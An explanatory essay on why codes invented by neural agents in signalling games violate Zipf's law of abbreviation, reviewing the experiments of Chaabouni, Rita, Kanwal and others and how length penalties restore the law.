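# Why codes invented by neural agents break the law of abbreviation, and what makes them more like human language

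## The law of abbreviation and the game used to test for it

In every spoken language that linguists have checked, the most frequently used words tend to be short. *The* and *have* are among the most common words in English, while longer words such as *information* and *administration* are much rarer. The American linguist George Kingsley Zipf described this pattern in 1935, and linguists now call it Zipf's law of abbreviation. He attributed it to economy, since speakers save effort when the words they use most often are short.

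An emergent code is a system of signals that nobody designed. Researchers place two neural networks in a game that they can win only by communicating, reward them for winning, and let them settle on a mapping from inputs to messages. They study these codes partly because people would like artificial agents that can talk with humans, and partly to learn which features of language the need to communicate can produce alone. The law of abbreviation is apparently not one of them, because the most frequent inputs tend to get the longest messages unless something in the training penalizes length or delay.

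### The signalling game

The usual test bed is a signalling game, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis in 1969. A speaker sees an input and sends a message, and a listener who sees only the message has to recover the input. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, built the version that is central to most of the later argument. Their game has 1,000 inputs with no inner structure. Each is a list of 1,000 numbers, all 0 except for a single 1 whose position identifies the input, so no two inputs resemble each other. The probability of the input at rank r is proportional to 1/r, so the most common input appears in about 13% of rounds and the thousandth is a thousand times rarer.

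The speaker and listener are both LSTMs, networks that process a sequence one symbol at a time and carry an internal state from each step to the next. The speaker converts the input into a starting state, then emits symbols from a fixed alphabet. The symbols initially have no meaning, and one of them serves as an end symbol that closes the message. If the speaker has not emitted the end symbol when the message is about to reach the maximum length (30 symbols in the main experiments), the program adds it. The listener reads the whole message, including the end symbol, before assigning a probability to each of the 1,000 inputs.

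Training adjusts both networks to minimize the same loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the listener gives to the correct input. Training does not specify which message the speaker should send for each input, and in the basic game the loss does not depend on message length.

For the listener, lowering the loss is routine. The loss varies smoothly with the listener's weights, so calculus gives the direction in which to change them. The speaker is harder to train, because its output is a choice among discrete symbols and there is no such thing as nudging the seventh symbol slightly towards the eighth. Chaabouni and colleagues therefore used a method of the REINFORCE type, which is trial and error made systematic:

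1. The speaker draws each symbol at random according to its current probabilities, and the listener guesses.
2. The algorithm compares the resulting loss L with b, a running average of past losses.
3. If L is below b, the algorithm makes that whole message more probable for that input; if L is above b, less probable.

The speaker's part of the training objective is (L − b) · log P(m), where P(m) is the speaker's probability of producing the message m. The factor L − b applies to the whole message, so it doesn't show which symbols helped the listener.

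A speaker that finds a partly useful message early in training might put nearly all its probability on that message and stop trying others, so it never finds a better one. To prevent this, the training includes an entropy bonus, a term that rewards the speaker for keeping its choice of symbols random. Training runs for 2,500 episodes of 100 batches, with 5,120 inputs per batch, or about 1.3 billion rounds in total. The experimenters then switch off the randomness, so that the speaker always emits its most probable symbol, and present each input once. A run counts as successful if the listener identifies more than 99% of the 1,000 inputs.

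### The law in human languages

Two easily confused laws are named after Zipf. Under Zipf's law of word frequencies, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common. *Cognitive limits shape language statistics* (Bellina and Servedio, 2025) finds that this holds for roughly the 8,000 most common words of a language, beyond which frequencies usually drop more steeply. The law of abbreviation relates a word's frequency to its length. Neither law implies the other. If English speakers swapped the forms *the* and *administration*, the list of frequencies would stay the same, but the fit between frequency and length would get worse. Experimenters using the signalling game can therefore impose the law of frequencies on the inputs and leave the lengths free.

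Evidence for the law of abbreviation in human language is unusually broad. *When iconicity stands in the way of abbreviation* cites a study of written words that covers 986 languages. Letter counts are only a rough measure of the effort of speaking, so *Direct and indirect evidence of compression of word lengths* (2023) measures the duration of spoken words and finds the law again in 46 languages from 14 families. Researchers have also found it in the signals of dolphins, bats and Formosan macaques. Exceptions outside ordinary vocabulary include chimpanzee gestures and figurative signals, which depict what they stand for.

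Whether frequency itself determines word length is more contested. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *Word lengths are optimized for efficient communication*, argued that a word's length depends more on how predictable it is in context. They measured this by average surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it, averaged over all the word's occurrences. Their argument draws on information theory. A channel can carry only so much information per second, so an efficient speaker would stay near that capacity by spending more time on surprising words and less on predictable ones. On this view, a speaker would use *rhino* where the context has made the animal obvious and *rhinoceros* where it is unexpected. Piantadosi and colleagues reported that average surprisal predicts length much better than frequency does in the 10 languages they studied.

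The result was influential but has not held up well. Meylan and Griffiths (2021), in *The Challenges of Large-Scale, Web-Based Language Datasets*, re-examined the word lists behind it, which came from web pages and film subtitles in 11 European languages. Many of the "words" were things like *hmmm* and *pfffff*, or English words in the data for Czech or Portuguese. Once they kept only dictionary words and handled accented characters properly, frequency had the stronger relation to length in most of the languages; Levshina (2022) singles out English and French as the exceptions. Koplenig, Kupietz and Wolfer (2022) tested the idea on a German corpus of about 43 billion words and found very little support for it.

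Pimentel, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Optimality of Word Lengths*, questioned the derivation as well as the data. They show that to keep each word's information rate close to capacity, its length should be proportional to its average surprisal plus the ratio of its variance to that average, rather than to the average alone. Their example is a word that carries 2 bits in ten contexts and 24 bits in an eleventh, so 4 bits on average, on a channel with a capacity of 2 bits per character. The 2011 formula gives the word 2 characters, which works tolerably in the first ten contexts but very badly in the eleventh, where the word carries 12 bits per character. The corrected formula gives it 7 characters, which reduces the average squared deviation from capacity from 10 to about 2.9.

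Pimentel and colleagues compared how well frequency and both the original and repaired versions of the surprisal theory predict word lengths in Wikipedia text in 13 languages. Frequency gave the smallest prediction error in every language and the highest correlation with length in every language except English. They also offer a plausible explanation for the 2011 finding by Piantadosi and colleagues, who had to rely on language models that looked back three words at most. When Pimentel and colleagues deliberately used weaker models to estimate surprisal, it became a better predictor of length, apparently because a weak model's estimates are closer to plain frequency. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) similarly found that correcting an error in how researchers computed word probabilities made surprisal a worse predictor of English word lengths.

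The question is not settled, partly because the 13 languages are mostly Eurasian and the texts are all encyclopaedia articles. Pimentel and colleagues also acknowledge that the mathematics slightly favours frequency, because they had to drop more of the realistic constraints on word forms to derive the surprisal predictions than to derive Zipf's. When they included every rare string in the data, the rank correlations in Italian, Spanish and Russian favoured surprisal. Still, Petrini and colleagues (2026) seem right to conclude in *The optimality of word lengths* that the predictability law is the weaker of the two and fails in some of the languages tested.

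The dispute between the rival theories matters less for the signalling game, because each round draws its input independently and there is no context to predict it from. An input's surprisal is therefore the negative logarithm of its frequency, so the theories rank the inputs in the same order.

### The shortest possible code, and a test against chance

To call a code efficient or wasteful one needs a number, and the natural one is the frequency-weighted mean length. Multiply the length of each message by the probability of its input and add up the results:

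E = p₁l₁ + p₂l₂ + … + p₁₀₀₀l₁₀₀₀

A long message for a rare input hardly moves E, whereas one extra symbol on the commonest input raises it by 0.13.

The optimal code is the one with the smallest possible E. It assigns messages to inputs in order of frequency, shortest first. With an alphabet of 40 symbols (39 ordinary ones plus an end symbol), every message must finish with the end symbol, which counts towards its length. There is therefore one message of length 1 (the end symbol alone), 39 of length 2 (any ordinary symbol, then the end symbol) and 39 × 39 = 1,521 of length 3. The most frequent input gets the message of length 1, ranks 2 to 40 get the messages of length 2, and the remaining 960 inputs get messages of length 3.

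| Inputs by rank | Message length | Share of all rounds | Contribution to E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 13.4% | 0.13 |
| 2 to 40 | 2 | 43.8% | 0.88 |
| 41 to 1,000 | 3 | 42.8% | 1.29 |

The contributions add up to about 2.29 symbols, as Chaabouni and colleagues also report. Human vocabularies come fairly close to this. For the 1,000 most common words in internet text, the same authors calculate 3.14 for Arabic and 3.68 for English, though the alphabets differ somewhat in size from the game's 40 symbols.

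A code can have a low E because its messages are short in general or because its more frequent inputs have shorter messages. Only the second is the law of abbreviation. To isolate it, Chaabouni and colleagues use a randomisation test that the linguist Ramon Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues introduced in a survey of human and animal communication. The test randomly reassigns a finished code's messages to the inputs, without changing the messages themselves, and computes E for the shuffled code. It repeats this 100,000 times. If no more than 0.5% of the shuffles have an E as low as the original code's, the code is significantly efficient. If no more than 0.5% have an E as high, it is significantly anti-efficient, meaning that its frequent inputs have longer messages than expected by chance. The survey found no anti-efficient system among humans or animals.

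In a shuffle, every message is equally likely to be assigned to every input, so the average E over many shuffles is the unweighted mean of the message lengths, which is 2.96 for the optimal code. The code's real E is far lower, at 2.29. The worst possible assignment, with the shortest messages going to the rarest inputs, gives about 2.99, so a code this compact has almost no room to be anti-efficient. A code that used 30 symbols for every input would be very wasteful, but the test would not detect this because all its shuffles would have the same E. The test result therefore has to be interpreted together with the value of E itself.

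### Effort or chance

Zipf explained the law of abbreviation as the result of two opposing pressures. Speakers want to keep everything short, but a language has few short forms and they are easy to confuse, so speakers also need longer, more distinctive forms to be understood. Using the short forms for the most frequent meanings resolves this conflict. Zipf called the underlying tendency the principle of least effort.

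In the 1950s the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot and the psychologist George Miller pointed out that the pattern also arises when nobody is trying to save effort. An example is a monkey at a typewriter that hits 26 letter keys and a space bar with equal probability, where a word is whatever appears between two spaces. To type a particular one-letter word, the monkey must hit that letter and then the space bar, which has a probability of 1 in 27 × 27, or 1 in 729. A particular two-letter word has a probability of 1 in 19,683, and each further letter makes a given word 27 times rarer. In a long enough text the most common words will therefore be the shortest, so the law of abbreviation holds. The monkey's words are frequent because they are short, which reverses Zipf's explanation.

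That argument does not carry over directly to the signalling game, where the frequencies of the inputs are fixed in advance, so Chaabouni and colleagues adapted it. They draw the inputs one by one without replacement, so that frequent inputs tend to come up early, and the monkey types a message for each. If an earlier input already has that message, the monkey tries again. The law now arises because short messages run out. With an alphabet of 5 symbols, about 59% of the monkey's attempts end within four keystrokes, but only 85 different messages are that short. Most of these go to the early inputs, which are mostly frequent, and later inputs get longer messages.

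Scarcity of this kind needs a small alphabet. With 40 symbols there are plenty of unused messages at nearly every length, and the monkey hits the end key so seldom that almost half of its attempts run on to the 30-symbol limit. The figures that Chaabouni and colleagues report show the effect fading:

| Alphabet size | E, optimal code | E, random typing | Random typing against its own shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
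| 5 | 3.55 | 7.56 | significantly efficient |
| 10 | 2.82 | 11.27 | significantly efficient |
| 40 | 2.29 | 21.30 | no different from chance |
| 1,000 | 1.86 | 29.67 | no different from chance |

So a code can pass the randomisation test even if nothing in its history favoured brevity, at least when its alphabet is small. But random typing does not produce a code close to optimal in these simulations. Even with 5 symbols, its messages are on average about twice as long as they need to be.

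Random typing has no purpose, yet it yields the law, so finding the law in a language is poor evidence that its speakers were economising. The 2011 predictability result met the same objection when Ferrer-i-Cancho and the cognitive scientist Fermín Moscoso del Prado Martín showed that random typing could reproduce it too, though Piantadosi and colleagues disputed the argument. More corpora will not settle this, but it would help to vary the pressures on speakers and see whether their words change.

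### An experiment with people

Kanwal, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Zipf's Law of Abbreviation and the Principle of Least Effort*, tested the law with a language of three words. They recruited 124 participants online and taught them names for two plant-like alien objects, one shown 24 times during training and the other 8 times. Each object had its own long name, *zopekil* or *zopudon*, but in half of its trials it was called *zop*. The short name was quick but ambiguous, so participants could not use it for both objects and still be understood. This reproduces, on a small scale, the conflict that Zipf had described.

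After identical training the participants went into one of four conditions, which switched a pressure for accuracy and a pressure for speed on or off:

- **Combined.** Participants played in pairs. One saw an object, chose one of its names, and sent it by holding down the mouse button while the letters appeared one at a time, 1.2 seconds apart. The partner then guessed the object. The pair that was both fastest and most accurate would win a bonus.
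- **Accuracy.** Pairs played the same game, but names arrived instantly whatever their length, and the only goal was correct guesses.
- **Time.** Participants played alone, with the slow letter-by-letter sending and a bonus for the shortest total time. No partner had to understand anything.
- **Neither.** Participants played alone and the computer recorded each name at once.

In the Accuracy condition, most participants used the long names for both objects. In the Time condition, most used *zop* for both. In the Combined condition, most pairs settled on *zop* for the frequent object and the long name for the rare one, as the law of abbreviation predicts. Participants in the Neither condition leaned towards the unambiguous long names. Some used the short name for the frequent object, but the extra preference for giving it to that object was much weaker than in the Combined condition (p < 0.001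 in the statistical model).

The frequent object accounts for three quarters of the trials, so the arrangement that most Combined pairs reached has a frequency-weighted mean length of 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 7 = 4 letters per name. The reverse arrangement, with *zop* for the rare object, is just as clear to a partner but averages 6 letters. Using the long names throughout averages 7, and using *zop* throughout averages only 3 but doesn't tell the partner which object is meant.

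Kanwal and colleagues also looked at how the Combined pairs' names changed during the game. The name for the frequent object became shorter, while the name for the rare one stayed long. Earlier experiments had shown that people shorten a description each time they reuse it. In one, "upsidedown martini glass in a wire stand" eventually shrank to "martini". If repetition alone caused the shortening, both names should have become shorter, only at different times. The pairs seem to have kept the rare object's name long because the short form was already used for the frequent object and would have been ambiguous.

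Roughly a third of the participants in the Combined condition missed the efficient solution and ended up with the reversed assignment or some other inferior one. The researchers suspect that these pairs happened to settle on a convention early and kept it because switching names halfway through would have caused mistakes.

The experiment is a good but partial reply to the random-typing objection. Training, names and frequencies were the same in all four conditions, so a purely statistical process unaffected by the players' incentives should have given the same result in each. The results differed, so incentives can produce the law. The experiment does not show that they produced it in English or Swahili, and Kanwal and colleagues say that random processes may also contribute. The lexicon was also very small, with only three forms, and participants could only pick from names that the experimenters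 supplied. Judging by their comments afterwards, some participants still regarded *zop* as a handy abbreviation rather than the object's name. Kanwal and colleagues reply that many words began as abbreviations, such as *bus* from *omnibus* and *pub* from *public house*. In a follow-up, *Language-users choose short words in predictive contexts in an artificial language task*, the same group found that people also favour the short form where context makes a word predictable. The sensitivity that Piantadosi and colleagues had in mind therefore does exist in speakers' choices, even if it has affected vocabularies less than they thought.

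Of the four conditions, Accuracy most resembles the basic signalling game. The players gain by being understood and lose nothing by using a long name instead of a short one. Chaabouni and colleagues make this comparison, noting that people in that position also prefer long names.

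## The finding: frequent inputs get the longest messages

Neural networks in the basic game favor long messages much more strongly than the people in the Accuracy condition, who at most chose a seven-letter name over a three-letter one. A trained speaker uses nearly the maximum length allowed for almost every input, and the most frequent inputs get the longest messages. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), a review of the field, calls the missing law of abbreviation perhaps the most illustrative mismatch between human and machine languages.

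### The trained codes

Chaabouni and colleagues tried alphabets of 3, 5, 10, 40 and 1,000 symbols with maximum lengths of 2, 6, 11 and 30. They included small alphabets because a speaker that picks symbols at random from a large one seldom picks the end symbol, so its messages tend to be long from the start. Forty is close to the average alphabet size of the four human languages they used for comparison. With 1,000 symbols, a speaker could name every input in two symbols, counting the end symbol. They could not test maximum lengths above 30 because of limited computer memory.

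The alphabet size and the length limit determine how many messages are possible. With 5 symbols, of which 4 are ordinary, and a limit of 6, there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 messages, which is enough in principle for 1,000 inputs. In practice, the networks needed far more spare messages than that to learn the game.

For each combination of alphabet and limit the researchers ran 48 trainings, made up of four pairings of network sizes, three strengths of the entropy bonus and four random starting points. They dropped combinations with three or fewer successful runs. In those that remained, an average of 25 of the 48 runs passed the 99% accuracy mark, and the results describe only these successful runs. The main comparisons use the limit of 30. With 40 symbols, the frequency-weighted mean lengths are:

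| Code | Frequency-weighted mean length (E) |
|---|---|
| Emergent code | 29.40 |
| Random typing | 21.30 |
| English, 1,000 most common words | 3.68 |
| Arabic, 1,000 most common words | 3.14 |
| Optimal code | 2.29 |

The emergent code is about eight times as long as English and nearly thirteen times as long as it needs to be. It is even longer than a code produced by random typing.

The randomisation test shows that frequent inputs get longer messages when the alphabet has 5, 10 or 40 symbols. The emergent codes have an E of 26.98, 26.73 and 29.40 respectively, and in each case fewer than 1 in 100,000 shuffles reached a value as high, so these codes are significantly anti-efficient. The code with 1,000 symbols is an exception. Its E is 29.98, about sixteen times the optimum, but roughly 93% of the shuffles have an E at least as high. Nearly every message in that code is close to the length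 limit, so length can hardly vary with frequency.

The limit also restricts how strong the effect can be with an alphabet of 40 symbols. *LazImpa* (Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux, 2020) trained the same kind of speaker and listener again and reported a mean message length of 29.6 symbols if every input counts equally and 29.91 if inputs are weighted by frequency. Weighting by frequency thus adds only about a third of a symbol. In the four human languages, it lowers the average word length from 5.46 letters to 3.55, a drop of almost two letters. The networks' code is anti-efficient beyond statistical doubt, but at this alphabet size it differs from human language far more in the overall length of its messages.

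Discarding about half of the runs could have left too many codes with long messages in the sample, if codes with short messages fail more often. Later experiments make it unlikely that this fully explains the finding. All six baseline runs by Rita and colleagues succeeded, under a slightly looser standard of 97% of inputs. Ueda and Washio (2021), in *On the Relationship between Zipf's Law of Abbreviation and Interfering Noise*, used an easier game with 256 inputs and 40 symbols. All 16 of their baseline runs passed 99%, and the messages were again close to the limit of 30.

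These replications are not fully independent, because all three groups used the same software toolkit and LSTM networks. Chaabouni and colleagues report that their main results also held under two other methods of training through discrete messages, when those methods succeeded. They left other architectures, such as transformers, to later work.

When Chaabouni and colleagues made all 1,000 inputs equally common, the messages were still very long, and significantly longer than random typing would produce (p < 10⁻⁹), so unequal frequencies are not what makes them long. A code for equally common inputs cannot be anti-efficient, since reassigning its messages to different inputs never changes E. Why training makes messages long in general is therefore a separate question from why it lengthens those for frequent inputs most. A plausible answer to the second question is that frequent inputs come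 up far more often in training, so anything that lengthens messages has more chances to act on theirs.

The comparison with human words is looser than it looks in the table. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper by Chaabouni and colleagues, objected that the paper confused the frequency of words with the frequency of the things words refer to. Many of the most common words, such as *the*, do not refer to anything. The published version describes the inputs as abstract word types for which the networks must find forms, which fixes the wording but does not make the game much more like English. The objection does not apply to the randomisation test, which involves no human words.

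### Before training

Speakers might produce overly long messages from the start, when their weights are random, and training might then fail to shorten them. To test this, Chaabouni and colleagues collected messages from 90 untrained speakers, 30 at each of three network sizes.

They found no such habit. An untrained speaker gives every symbol about the same probability at every step, so its chance of stopping at each step is about 1 in 5 with an alphabet of 5 symbols and 1 in 40 with an alphabet of 40. With messages limited to 30 symbols, the average lengths should be about 5 and 21 symbols, and the measured lengths matched.

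The researchers then had the speakers name the inputs the way the monkey did, trying again whenever a message already belonged to an earlier input. Under this rule, the untrained speakers' messages became indistinguishable from random typing, so they followed the law of abbreviation when the alphabet was small.

Training reverses the pattern. With 5 symbols, E rises from about 7.6 for random typing to 27.0 for the trained code, and the code goes from significantly efficient to significantly anti-efficient. With 10 symbols, E rises from about 11.3 to 26.7. With 40 symbols, random typing does not follow the law of abbreviation, so there is no pattern to reverse.

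However, the claim that the law is present before training depends on a rule against duplicate messages, which the experimenters imposed. In another version of the test, they accepted the first message a speaker produced, even if another input already had it. Short messages were then not scarce, so nothing linked length to frequency. Chaabouni and colleagues defend the rule as reasonable because a speaker has to keep its messages distinct to win the game. The finished code does need distinct messages, but a speaker in training doesn't name the inputs one after another and reject duplicates. It starts with heavily overlapping messages for all 1,000 inputs and gradually separates them. The test shows convincingly that untrained speakers have no bias towards length, but it is weaker evidence that the code ever obeys the law during training.

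The speaker has no initial tendency to produce long messages, so Chaabouni and colleagues looked for the cause in the listener. They found that even untrained listeners distinguish the long emergent messages more easily than shorter codes.

### What this means for the chance explanation

The emergent codes refute the most extreme form of the random-typing objection, the claim that any system giving distinct strings to things of unequal frequency must follow the law of abbreviation. The codes are successful systems of this kind, yet they give longer messages to more frequent inputs.

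Ferrer-i-Cancho, Bentz and Seguin (2019) argue in *Optimal coding and the origins of Zipfian laws* that the law of abbreviation has real exceptions, so it cannot be dismissed as inevitable and therefore meaningless. They list the neural networks' code with several natural systems in which more frequent signals are longer or greater in magnitude: the full-body gestures of chimpanzees, the calls of female hyraxes, the phrases in male gibbons' solos, and the designs of European heraldry. Most of these cases became known after the survey that had found no anti-efficient system among humans or animals, so the neural networks are less unusual than they seemed in 2019.

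A more modest objection remains, which is that chance can produce the law and may have done so in human languages. Results from the untrained speakers support the first part. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that the law generally comes from a balance between the pressures on speakers and listeners, not from trivial statistics. Their experiment does show that such pressures can overwhelm the statistical tendency, but it cannot show which of the two shaped English or Arabic, where there may have been no comparable push towards long words for chance to overcome.

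The lengths at 40 symbols are weaker evidence against chance than they seem. Random typing gives an E of 21.30 and doesn't follow the law, whereas English and Arabic follow it and have an E below 4. Much of this difference arises because the simulated monkey hits the end key only once in 40 strokes. Miller originally imitated English with a monkey that hits the space bar 18% of the time. At that rate, the average attempt would be about 5.5 symbols long, and a third of attempts would end within two keystrokes. Only 40 different messages are that short, so some of the scarcity of short messages would return. A fairer comparison would let the frequency of the end key vary, and the gap between random typing and human language would then be much smaller.

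Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues also dispute the assumption that random typing has nothing to do with economy, which they say appears in both Chaabouni and colleagues' paper and the 2017 study with alien objects. In the original typing model, the most common words are also the shortest, and every possible string eventually occurs, so swapping words or replacing them with unused strings could not reduce the average length. Random typing is in this sense an optimal code, and finding the law there does not count against explanations based on efficiency.

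The proof is correct but has little bearing on the signalling game, because it depends on the typing itself determining how frequent each word is. In the game, the frequencies are set beforehand, and the monkey's code is far from optimal. Showing that a pattern is optimal also doesn't show what caused it. Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues caution that random typing may not satisfy the constraints on natural languages well enough to model them.

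### What fills the messages

A message of 30 symbols could carry far more information than is needed to pick out one input among 1,000. Most of the extra length is repetition. Untrained speakers use all symbols about equally often, but by the end of training a few symbols dominate, and symbol frequencies are more uneven than letter frequencies in human languages.

When some symbols are much more common than others, some repetition would occur by chance. To allow for this, Chaabouni and colleagues generated 25 control codes with the same average length and symbol frequencies as the emergent code, but in random order. Pairs of adjacent symbols were distributed much more unevenly in the emergent code than in the controls, mainly because the speaker tends to repeat the same symbol. In more than 97.5% of the runs with a length limit of 30, the most common symbols followed themselves more often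 than their frequencies would predict. The repetition increases with the length limit, and human words have no comparable repetition.

In a code with 5 symbols, the sample messages for the third and fourth most common inputs both open with a 1, two 4s, a run of 1s and then a run of 4s. They can differ only in the lengths of those runs or in the symbols that follow.

Rita and colleagues test which symbols the listener depends on by replacing one symbol in a finished message with another drawn at random and checking whether the listener still guesses the right input. If the guess changes, the symbol is informative. They do this separately for each position except the last, because the end symbol has to stay in place for the listener to make its guess.

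Suppose, as an invented example, that the speaker's message for input 212 is 4 4 4 2 9, followed by the end symbol. The test might go as follows:

| Symbol replaced | Message the listener reads | Guess | Informative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 4 4 2 9 | 212 | – |
| First | **7** 4 4 2 9 | 212 | No |
| Second | 4 **1** 4 2 9 | 212 | No |
| Third | 4 4 **8** 2 9 | 212 | No |
| Fourth | 4 4 4 **5** 9 | 640 | Yes |
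| Fifth | 4 4 4 2 **3** | 38 | Yes |

The message has two informative symbols out of five, an information density of 40%. In the real codes, which have a vocabulary of 40 symbols and a maximum length of 30, Rita and colleagues found an average of 3.33 informative symbols in messages that average 29.6 symbols, a density of 11%. Nearly all of the informative symbols come just before the end symbol, so the listener learns almost nothing about the input from most of the message.

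In their analysis, they then removed the uninformative positions from the messages and measured what was left. The shortened messages obey the law of abbreviation, with fewer symbols for frequent inputs, although nothing in the training rewards this. Their lengths are also fairly close to those of the optimal code, which averages 1.96 symbols when all inputs count equally and the end symbol is excluded. So the speaker's code seems to consist of an efficient code preceded by a great deal of padding, which makes the code as a whole anti-efficient.

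Rita and colleagues add that the informative parts of the messages are more efficient than human words, but the comparison favours the networks because it strips the uninformative parts from their messages and leaves human words whole. Human words would also shrink under the same test, since most readers would still recognise *administration* with one wrong letter in the middle.

The test can also miss information because it changes only one symbol at a time. If the listener in the invented example needs to see at least one 4 among the first three symbols, replacing any one of them will not reveal this, and the test will count all three as uninformative. This could happen especially in codes with many repeated symbols. Replacing a symbol also leaves the message's length unchanged, so the test cannot show whether the listener uses the length. The figure of 3.33 is therefore best read as the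 number of symbols that the listener needs individually. It does not mean that the listener could understand the message from its last three or four symbols alone.

The evidence for where the information sits is stronger. Ueda and Washio used a more thorough version of the test, which tries every possible substitute at a position and records the share that mislead the listener. They too found that messages become more informative from beginning to middle to end. They tested networks trained with a modified loss meant to discourage needless length, so the information comes late even when the pressure towards long messages is weaker.

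Rita and colleagues followed accuracy and average message length through four baseline runs and found that messages grew long before communication succeeded, even though the listener needs so few symbols. At the start the listener gets about 13% of rounds right, which is what it would score by recognising only the most common input. The messages then grow longer with little effect on accuracy, and communication begins to succeed only when they average more than about 25 symbols. The researchers take this to mean that exploring long messages is key to learning the game. The order of events in four runs cannot establish that, since something else in the training could cause both the length and the success, but it does show that the padding was not a late addition to a code that already worked.

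## First explanation: speakers pay nothing for length

Zipf's explanation of the law needs two opposing pressures, and the basic signalling game has only one of them. The listener has to tell messages apart, but the speaker has no fatigue or time pressure, so a message of 30 symbols is no harder to send than a message of 2. Chaabouni and colleagues attribute the anti-efficient code to this imbalance, in which the listener's side of the game favours long messages and nothing on the speaker's side limits their length. *Word-order biases in deep-agent emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) had already suggested giving networks some notion of effort to make their language more like human language.

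The lack of a penalty on length would not by itself make messages long. With an alphabet of 40, an untrained speaker averages about 21 symbols per message. If length made no difference, training would not be expected to raise that average to 29, so something must reward the extra symbols. This explanation therefore needs evidence that longer messages help the listener, as well as evidence that penalizing the speaker for length restores the law of abbreviation.

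### What an untrained listener can tell apart

The listener's hidden state is a list of numbers that changes with every symbol, and the listener bases its guess on the values at the end of the message. Two messages that leave it in nearly the same state lead to nearly the same guess, so training has to move the two states further apart. If the states are already far apart before training, the listener has less to learn.

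Chaabouni and colleagues measured these distances in 50 untrained listeners with random weights. Each listener read every message in a code, and the team calculated the distance between the hidden states for each pair of messages. The average over all pairs is a rough measure of how easily a new listener could learn the code. The team compared emergent codes with random typing, the optimal code and words from human languages, using several alphabet sizes and a length limit of 30.

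The emergent messages had the highest average distance. Random typing came close only with an alphabet of 1,000 symbols, when nearly all its messages are also about 30 symbols long. Human words were hard for these listeners to tell apart, so the researchers doubted that LSTM networks would ever develop a natural-looking lexicon without some added pressure.

The likely reason is that a listener starts every message from the same state, and with random weights each symbol changes that state only a little. Short messages therefore leave the listener close to its starting state, and they all end with the same symbol.

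This is good evidence that the advantage of long messages comes from the listener's architecture. The emergent messages came from speakers that had trained with other listeners, so the 50 untrained listeners could not have adapted to them. But average distance is a crude measure, because a code can have a high average and still contain many pairs of messages whose states nearly coincide, which a listener would confuse. The emergent messages also contain long runs of the same symbol, and a run might push the hidden state further in one direction than a mixture would. The result with 1,000 symbols suggests that length matters a good deal, because random typing there produces long messages without the runs. A comparison with messages of equal length in scrambled order would have settled whether the runs matter too.

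The idea that long messages are useful because they are distinctive is also somewhat at odds with what Rita and colleagues found in trained codes, where only three or four symbols near the end of the message affect the listener's guess when changed individually. Perhaps the extra symbols help early in training, when the listener's weights are still close to random, and become padding once it has learned to rely on the last few. That would fit their runs, in which messages lengthened before communication succeeded, but nobody has tested it directly.

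The distance test also doesn't explain why frequent inputs get the longest messages, since an untrained listener hasn't been exposed to how often each input occurs. That pattern must still come from how much more often those inputs appear in training.

### Charging for each symbol

To supply the missing pressure, Chaabouni and colleagues added a length cost to the loss:

L′ = L + α · |m|

Here L is the original loss, |m| is the number of symbols in the message including the end symbol, and α sets the penalty per symbol. The penalty affects only the speaker, because the listener doesn't control the message's length. The training method doesn't need to change, because once the loss includes the penalty, trial and error makes a short message more probable than a long one that works equally well.

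Because the loss is a negative logarithm, an extra symbol at α = 0.5 lowers the total loss only if it multiplies the probability of the correct input by more than e^0.5, or about 1.65. If a speaker sends only the end symbol, the listener can do no better than guess according to the known frequencies. This gives an average loss of about 5.2 for these 1,000 inputs, and the penalty of 0.5 for the single symbol brings the total to about 5.7. A code with the old average length of 29.40 would have a total loss of 14.7 even if the listener understood it perfectly. At α = 0.5, the code that networks develop without a length penalty therefore does much worse than sending only the end symbol.

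With 40 symbols and a limit of 30, the results at α = 0.5 were:

| Code | Frequency-weighted mean length (E) |
|---|---|
| Emergent, no length cost | 29.40 |
| Emergent, α = 0.5 | 7.22 |
| English | 3.68 |
| Optimal code | 2.29 |

The code with the length penalty obeys the law of abbreviation. It is significantly more efficient than chance, since fewer than 1 in 100,000 shuffles have an E as low. But it is still about twice as long as English and three times as long as it needs to be.

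The law holds mainly for the most frequent inputs. Message length rises with rank over the 40 most frequent inputs, then stays roughly level for the other 960. The incentives explain this fairly well. An unnecessary symbol on the most common input adds about 0.067 to the average loss, while one on the input at rank 500 adds about 0.00013, so ordering the rare inputs' message lengths by frequency would barely reduce the loss.

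Raising α, the penalty on message length, makes the code more efficient, up to a point. Chaabouni and colleagues varied α in the setting with 1,000 symbols, where the code learned without a penalty is the most wasteful. At α = 1, message lengths came close to those of the optimal code, which averages 1.86 symbols per message. At larger values, the networks did not learn to communicate at all. Even moderate penalties slowed learning and reduced the number of successful runs.

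When the length penalty α is just above 1, the failure must come from learning, because communication is still worthwhile there. With an alphabet of 1,000 symbols, a perfectly understood optimal code scores better than silence until α reaches about 6, although letting a few common inputs share a message becomes worthwhile somewhat earlier. An untrained speaker with this alphabet produces messages of almost 30 symbols, so at α = 1 it can save nearly 29 points by shortening them to nothing, while perfect communication would save about 5. Shortening is also easier to learn, since the speaker only has to make the end symbol more probable, whereas communication needs coordinated changes in two networks. A high penalty therefore rewards the speaker for falling silent before the listener has learned to understand anything.

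*Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication* finds the same problem in a much simpler game. One agent is in state 1 or state 2 and can send X, send Y or stay silent. Each signal carries a penalty smaller than the reward for successful communication, but the agents may still never start to communicate. The signals mean nothing at first, so sending them only incurs the penalty, and the speaker learns to stop unless the pair drifts past a certain threshold of agreement by chance. The threshold rises with the penalty, and the time needed to cross it grows exponentially. One way around the problem is to keep the penalty small until communication works, as Rita and colleagues did by tying it to accuracy.

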